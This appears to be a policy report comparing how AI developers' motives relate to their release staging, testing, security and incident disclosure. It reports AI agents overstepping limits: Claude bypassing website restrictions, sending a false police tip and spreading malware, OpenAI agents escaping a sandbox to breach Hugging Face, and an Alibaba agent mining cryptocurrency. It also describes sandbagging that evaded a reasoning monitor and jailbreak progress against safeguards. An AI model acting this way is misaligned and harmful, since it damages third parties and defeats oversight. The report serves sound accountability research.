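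If an organization's stated reason for building AI predicts its safety practices, organizations with different reasons should stage their releases differently. In June, however, the US government intervened in two of the year's most important releases, which makes the comparison harder.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-known precedent for staged release. In February OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published the middle two versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on November 5. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and its charter was ten months old, so a safety motive explains this decision better than it explains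 most later release decisions.

The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. OpenAI described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) and in its announcement of the full version. In a Cornell University study, readers gave text from the full version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and text from the next-largest version 6.72, so releasing the full version added little danger from more believable text. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full version's text, and the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

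A staged release limits access only until someone else releases a comparable model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own full-size copy of GPT-2, which had cost roughly $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's staged release had delayed access to a model of that size by about six months. Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and the lack of misuse seemed to support them, although it could also mean that the precaution had worked.

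### Five releases in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and ended by publishing the full model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep the weights of their leading models private and give customers access to the models over the internet, so they can change the terms or switch a model off at any time. Moonshot, a Chinese company that sells the Kimi models, still publishes weights. It provisionally counts as commercial in this report.

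| Release | Stated motive | First users | Wider access | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Safety | April 7: partners that maintain important software | None; a safeguarded successor came 63 days later | Choice of users |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Safety | June 9: the public | Suspended June 12, back from July 1 | Filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model |
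| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Safety, with high doubt | June 26: about 20 organizations | July 9 | Refusals and filters |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Safety, with high doubt | September 3: selected organizations | Paying users over the following days | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Commercial | October 23: first release | Weights published November 4 | Removal of cyberattack material from training |

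The second table covers what the two safety companies tested and how they documented it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. METR, Epoch AI, Irregular and SecureBio are private organizations that do similar work.

| Release | Main dangers tested | Outside testers | Time for outside testing | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behavior | Government bodies, METR, Epoch AI and others | Very short for some AI-research tests | System card the same day, with corrections the next |
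| Claude Fable 5 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, misaligned behavior | US government, UK AISI, private firms, paid bug hunters | Over 1,000 hours of bug hunting; a brief first window for UK AISI | System card the same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks and biology, among others | A US government testing center, private testers | Continued during the limited preview | Preview system card the same day, fuller results promised later |
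| GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misaligned behavior | UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, four private firms | Limited for UK AISI | System card the same day, with revisions later that month |

### Anthropic limits who can use Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on February 24. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public.

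Instead, on April 7, Anthropic gave access to partners that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing whose terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them, because defenders often need to do things that would look suspicious if a stranger did them.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this decision. The company had judged that catastrophic risks remained low under the framework. So it held back a valuable product that its own rules would have allowed it to sell, which is some of the best evidence in this comparison that motive can affect a release. It also means that the framework didn't cover the danger that worried the company most. Outsiders can't easily rely on a promise that depends on leaders' judgment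 at the time, even if that judgment was good in this case.

Safety may not have been the only reason for limiting the April release. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, and committed $100 million in usage credits to the program. Fable 5 arrived two months later at less than half that price. A model that was expensive to run, and perhaps short of computing power, would have been hard to sell widely in April anyway. Limited capacity did affect the next release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until it had enough capacity, a form of staging unrelated to safety.

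Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. When its filters detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Mythos 5, with some filters removed, to the existing partners. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would catch harmless requests, and wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

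Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share one underlying model, and organizations must pass a vetting program to use the less restricted version. Staged release used to mean that everyone would eventually get the same access. Here, access depends on the type of customer rather than the date, and the most dangerous abilities may never become generally available.

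### Moonshot removes material and publishes the weights

Moonshot tried to restrict what its model could do for all users. According to The Next Web's report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights twelve days after the first release.

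The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model still gained 48 percentage points, instead of the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and published the rest. One plausible reason for the modest effect is that hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove.

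Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the material, so it still offers some protection if the weights are stolen. Anthropic's filters would not, because they run on servers that it controls. However, anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it further on the missing material, and nobody will be monitoring the result. Moonshot also can't withdraw those copies if testers later discover a serious problem, whereas Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government ordered it to restrict access.

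Moonshot showed some interest in safety by accepting a worse score on a test that some customers value. Open weights also let defenders in countries that Anthropic does not serve inspect and repair their own software. The two models also seem not to have been equally dangerous, though they were tested differently. But Moonshot's precaution is the only one of the five that fits a business built on giving the weights away, just as Anthropic's fits a business that charges for access. Business model seems to have determined which precautions were possible, while motive seems to have determined, at most, how far each company took them.

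### When the government decides

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

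According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which this technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but argued that this order lacked the clear and fair process such a power needs. This account is one-sided because the government has not published the evidence.

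Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access on July 1. A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them.

On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to organizations that the government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported. About 20 organizations had access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026) called the release the first of a leading American model under a government-managed access list.

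In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request, and that this should not become the usual practice because it keeps good tools from defenders and other users. Later in the document, OpenAI gave its own reason for the "phased release", which was that tests can't capture every way people might use or combine a model. Both reasons may be true, but because OpenAI stated a preference for broad access and also took credit for a cautious release, the release is hard to use as evidence of its motive.

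The limited preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing center, examined the model, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source described the outcome to Axios as a green light. A White House official objected that no permission "is required or granted" and cited a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing.

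Formally, Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a request, but a request is hard to refuse from a government that has just forced a competitor's model off the market. A purely commercial company would have had the same reasons to cooperate, so neither the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol nor the suspension of Fable 5 is strong evidence of motive.

### OpenAI applies its own rules to Astra

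GPT-6 Astra is a better test of OpenAI, because the company gave its own safety framework as the reason for the precautions. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level of cyberattack ability that triggers its strongest safeguards. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it is unusual for any company to publish bad news about an unreleased product within a day.

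OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stronger refusals, more monitoring and stricter isolation of its training systems. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and it didn't restart one large training run until August 28. Astra's release therefore reflects both OpenAI's rules and its reaction to a recent embarrassment.

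The public launch came 27 days after the first warning, on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The comparison fits the first day better than the rest of the month because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organizations received the model first but all paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced tasks such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI reserved those tasks for a small group of testers and planned to give other vetted defenders access later. Astra's release therefore resembles Fable 5's, with a restricted version for the public and a less restricted one for approved users.

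OpenAI also rated Astra more severely than the results from Irregular, one of its outside testers, required. The Critical level involves attacks on well-protected real systems without human guidance. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra succeed against a browser and an operating system, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that mainly wanted to sell quickly could have used Irregular's result to argue for the lower rating and lighter safeguards.

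On December 1, about three months after the public began using GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra starting access. UK AISI considered the results consistent with the Critical rating for both models.

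### How much time outside testers get

Anthropic and OpenAI both have many outside testers, but a tester with a few days can do much less than one with a month. The two companies' records on giving testers enough time are similar and not very good.

In April, some of the outside testing of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained", in Anthropic's words, which limited the number of experiments the model could run. In June, UK AISI had a short initial period to attack Fable 5's safeguards and made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a method that lets users treat a model as if its safeguards did not exist. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway. It argued that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, so a developer should make them slow and expensive to find and watch for their use. This argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the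 testers had been able to finish.

OpenAI's record has the same weakness. UK AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model was released. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. UK AISI also had too little time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

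Other testers did report results on Astra. Four private firms looked for ways around its safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio reported that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in six, though some of those answers may have been harmless.

More time would not solve every problem. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on an exam about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time, though it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra doing this on its own. Publishing that finding went against OpenAI's interest. The finding also weakens the evidence from every other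 test in the document that relies on the model doing its best.

Both companies now check models before their own staff use them widely. Anthropic's first such review took 24 hours. Outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had ended only after broad internal use, but Astra had to pass tests and then go through a period of restricted internal access first. OpenAI made this change after the break-in and the new risk rating, so capability and experience explain it better than the company's mission, which had been in its charter since 2018.

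As the racing theory predicts, both companies kept the precautions that don't delay a launch and shortened those that do. The main exception is OpenAI's August delay, which lasted weeks while Anthropic was already selling a comparable model.

### Late and missing system cards

All four releases in the second table had a system card on release day. This was much less common a year earlier, and the best-known failures to provide one show no clear pattern by the organization's stated reason for building AI.

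| Model | Stated motive | Public release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Safety | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | Published when access widened |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Safety | April 14, 2025 | None | Not a frontier model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Scientific | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | The release was experimental |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Scientific | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | No formal explanation; an adviser said xAI had run tests |

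Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it used experimental releases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to gather feedback, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. But the public could use the model, and calling a model experimental doesn't change its danger, which depends on what it can do and who can use it. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

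xAI took longer and explained less. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly for releasing Grok 4 without any safety documentation. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the results did not appear until the card came out six weeks after launch.

OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, 23 days after release, a delay one day longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Until then, OpenAI had at least limited the tool to its most expensive subscription. It published no card for GPT-4.1, saying that the model did not advance the frontier. OpenAI's stated safety motive evidently did not prevent either decision. None of these well-known cases involves Anthropic, so the difference is again between Anthropic and the other companies, not between companies that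 state a safety motive and those that don't.

On-time publication of the 2026 cards is weaker evidence of motive than it would have been in 2025, because California now requires large developers to publish a report of this kind when they release a new frontier model. A card published on time can also change later. OpenAI revised Astra's card on September 9 to explain the limits of its tests of the model's behavior, and on September 22 to correct scores on a health test. Visible corrections are a good practice, but anyone who decided to buy on launch day relied on the earlier version.

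The timing of DeepSeek's documents on V4 hardly matters, since the Future of Life Institute found no tests for catastrophic abilities in them.

### Motive against the other explanations

Government action best explains the suspension of Fable 5 and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining releases, it helps to compare cases that share one factor but differ in another.

Comparing models from the same company holds motive fixed. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same safeguards it had used for the previous generation. It rated both models one level below Astra for cyberattack capability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but kept selling its less capable models normally. At both companies, the precautions varied with the model's abilities.

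Comparing companies with similarly capable models comes closer to holding capability fixed. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, puts the versions of its models that are best at cyberattacks behind separate access tiers. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October, only selected users could try the model, though limited computing power could also explain that restriction. Still, Google has a scientific motive, or arguably a safety one, and its access restrictions look much like those of the two safety companies. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell access to their best models instead of publishing the weights.

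Among the leading American developers, capability predicts staging better than motive does. Business model better explains the difference between Anthropic and Moonshot. Neither capability nor business model fully explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when its own framework did not require it, or why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when no company had such a framework. In both cases, a safety-motivated developer set a precedent at some disadvantage to itself, and others later did something similar.

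Two cases are a small sample, and there is another explanation for them. The first company to build a model with a new dangerous ability has to decide what to do with it before any other company does, and in 2019 and April 2026 that company happened to have a safety motive. A better test would be a company without a safety motive building such a model first, with no precedent to follow and no order from the US government.

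## Security, incidents and reviews by outsiders with internal access

Giving a dangerous model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, works only as long as nobody else can copy the weights. Developers publish little about how they protect the weights, so a lot of what outsiders know about model security comes from failures.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for model security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. It defines five levels, each by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop.

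| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The study describes 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also recommends measures for each security level. An outsider can compare these with the measures a developer says it has taken, such as limiting how many people can reach the weights. A match shows that the developer is trying, but only a test or a real attack can show whether the measures work. The first version of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5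 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

Developers rarely say which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave a personal estimate instead. Similarly, the audit of White House commitments found public evidence for only about 17% of the security items.

Anthropic has made one of the more specific claims. In May 2025 it adopted its own stricter security standard, ASL-3, as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targets the company. If it works as intended, it is at or slightly below level 3.

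Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger effort that began in April 2026, after the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused work on most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. The effort was expensive but is weak evidence of a safety motive, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets and a purely commercial developer would want to protect them too.

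Other developers have mostly published security goals. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly level 2 security on RAND's scale for models that could help people build weapons, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. xAI aimed to protect its model from a motivated thief without state backing, which is about level 3. OpenAI ties its security requirements to its own risk ratings instead. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so RAND's scale applies only to models it hasn't released. These examples don't show a clear difference by motive.

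### Leaks and exposed systems

The exposures that companies have confirmed are more informative, although the ones below involved code, documents, keys and chat records rather than weights.

Anthropic had two security incidents within days of each other, shortly before it announced Mythos Preview. It had kept thousands of internal files on a publicly accessible system, including a draft announcement of the model. Then it accidentally released about 1,900 files, or 512,000 lines of code, from its programming tool Claude Code, as The Spokesman-Review reported. Anthropic said that the second incident exposed no sensitive customer data and was a packaging mistake, "not a security breach". That distinction matters for how much blame Anthropic deserves, but competitors could still read the code.

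Companies with other motives have made similar mistakes. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of hearing from Wiz. That spring, an xAI employee accidentally published a key that gave access to private models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. A researcher told Meta about a flaw that let users of its chatbot read other people's prompts. Meta fixed it in about a month and paid the researcher $10,000.

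DeepSeek and xAI both have a scientific motive, but DeepSeek responded in less than an hour while xAI left a key working for two months. Anthropic's safety motive did not prevent basic errors. Its leaks may matter more than the lack of stolen weights suggests. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five levels to the methods behind AI models and identified 44 ways to steal them. Weights are a digital object that a company can lock up, but methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

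### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken actions on real websites that nobody had intended, both in tests and in the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
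- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

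In October, Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint is fair, because a false lead in a murder case can do damage in two months, and only Anthropic could have known that a model had written it.

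Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal but still suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported the suspension. Tests without the internet reveal less about how a model will behave when customers connect it to the internet. The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the reported actions happened during ordinary internal use.

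### Earlier break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than four incidents it had disclosed on July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

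Anthropic noticed none of this when it happened. According to Fortune (2026), it searched 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in, and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, which happened in January, until August, when staff were gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's first explanation didn't hold up either. In July the company said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company also sent Congress a letter blaming the configuration error rather than the models' goals, and later backed away from that claim. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models tended to explain away good evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic edited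 the record of the worst case to make this evidence clearer, Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic published the full record of that case so that others could check its analysis.

OpenAI had more warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its tests were already using a shared software server to communicate with one another in May, and caused an outage there in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents later used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other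 companies?* (2026).

On August 18 OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the agents had also reached systems belonging to customers of other companies.

### Incidents at xAI and Alibaba

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts on the social network X, where users saw them immediately. xAI apologized four days later and published Grok's new instructions. The company said that a faulty update had been active for 16 hours and that outdated code had made Grok echo extremist posts.

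Alibaba's case is closer to those at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that Alibaba researchers published in December 2025, describes an agent that, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity, which staff first took for an ordinary security problem. They responded by adding safety examples to the agent's training. The account is a short passage in a long paper about training methods.

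| Incident | Stated motive | Who noticed first | Developer's public disclosure | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-ins during tests | Safety | Anthropic, months late in at least one case | July 30 and September 9, 2026; about eight months after the earliest | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for test partners |
| Claude's false police tip | Safety | Anthropic | October 9, 2026, two to three months later | No live internet in internal evaluations |
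| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Safety, with high doubt | OpenAI's monitor raised an early alert; Hugging Face detected the break-in | The same month | Slower development and an overhaul of training systems |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Scientific | Users | Four days later | Old code removed, instructions published |
| Alibaba agent's cryptocurrency mining | Commercial | Alibaba's firewall | In a research paper; date of incident not given | Safety examples added to training |

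A safety motive doesn't seem to have improved detection. Alibaba's ordinary firewall caught something similar to what Anthropic missed for months, although the two companies' systems were set up differently. xAI disclosed its problem fastest, but it would have struggled to hide posts that millions of people could read.

Anthropic stands out for how much it published about incidents the public might never have discovered, and for how broad its fixes were. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, paused some of its own training, and then asked every partner that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. But it started looking for incidents only after a competitor's embarrassment, and OpenAI, whose motive is harder to classify, also made burdensome changes. Both companies had just broken into other people's computers, which would have put pressure on any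 company, whatever its motive.

### Why careful developers can look worse

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many it has, how many it notices and how many it publishes. Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes all 16 that it notices. A careless developer has 60 incidents, notices 20% of them and publishes a quarter of those, which is three. Judged by published incidents, the careless developer appears about five times safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

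A company can easily miss rare incidents if it reviews only a sample of its records. The three incidents Anthropic found in July consisted of six runs out of the 141,006 it searched. A random tenth of those runs would have had a 53% chance (0.9^6) of including none of the six. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the evaluations had run, so finding no incidents would have been weak evidence that none had occurred.

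The same applies to less dramatic failures. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had missed a gap in one of its filters for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights, among other topics, training that directly rewarded bad behavior and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that publishes no such report never has to admit to these mistakes.

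One partial remedy is to count only incidents that outsiders notice. If outsiders notice one in ten at either company, the careful developer in the example has two and the careless one has six, which ranks them correctly. But outsiders don't watch every developer equally. In August, for example, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute could discover this only because it had a version of the model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. A developer that gives testers no such access avoids that kind of finding.

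### What METR found inside Anthropic

A reviewer with internal access can see incidents and weaknesses that a company hasn't published. METR has done several such reviews at Anthropic. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and in May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research (METR, 2026). Both times, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report.

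The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

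METR's agreement is therefore poor evidence that a safety motive produces safer models. If the risk is low because a model can't yet do much harm, a careless developer with an equally limited model could get the same verdict.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Grades based on public documents, including those in the AI Safety Index, may therefore have been too high for Anthropic's monitoring. They may have been too high for other companies as well, but nobody has published a similar comparison for most of them.

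This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

METR had much more access in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in its amended share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests the review may have influenced this decision,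 though Anthropic could already have been preparing the change.

The public can check less of this deeper review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company might do this because it worries about an AI race or because it wants to protect trade secrets, and the redactions would look the same either way. METR could still say that material had been redacted and freely publish its overall conclusions about risk.

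Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also receives free use of models from the companies it assesses. Its published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against favoritism. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which no amount of candor can change.

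In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This access would make it harder for the company to choose what the evaluators see, but would not let them stop anything.

### Whether other developers allow similar reviews

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Apart from any redactions disclosed in the report, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR also lists Amazon as a participant in its pilots. Of these five companies, two have a safety motive, one has a scientific motive and two have a commercial motive.

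Outside reviews at OpenAI have come closest to those at Anthropic. METR has tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents inside the company, as it has Anthropic's, and briefly investigated the behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has let METR publish detailed criticism of its successive risk reports. This is some evidence that a safety motive leads to deeper outside review, although it comes mainly from one company.

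A company's willingness to take part in METR's pilots is more closely linked to membership of the Frontier Model Forum than to its stated reason for building AI. All five companies in the pilots are members, and METR names no developer from outside the Forum.

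## Organizations whose mission, pledges or legal duties changed

Anthropic has let METR publish more criticism of it than any other developer has, but that could be due to its founders or customers as much as its mission. Comparing an organization with itself over time removes some of these other explanations, because many of them stay the same. If an organization's stated reason for building AI matters, its safety practices should change when that reason changes and otherwise stay the same.

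A company that rewrites its mission has often also just found new investors, grown quickly and met stronger rivals, and any of these could explain a change in its safety practices. It helps to compare it with a company that kept its mission while facing the same rivals. If OpenAI changes its mission, Anthropic doesn't, and the safety practices of both get worse by the same amount, the new mission probably made little difference.

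### OpenAI's mission from 2016 to 2024

The IRS can use the mission statement on a nonprofit's annual form to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's statement for every year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Main change | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | First version, with a wish to share plans and capabilities openly | To "help the world build safe AI technology" |
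| 2018–2019 | Open sharing removed | Same |
| 2020 | "As a whole" removed after "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI itself | To "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | "Safely" added before "benefits humanity" | Both "safely" and "safe" |
| 2024 | One short sentence replaces everything else | None |

These six versions amount to five changes, one fewer than Gioino (2026) counted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Gioino also wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier form, but OpenAI didn't add that word until the form for 2022. Before then, it had used other words to promise safe technology.

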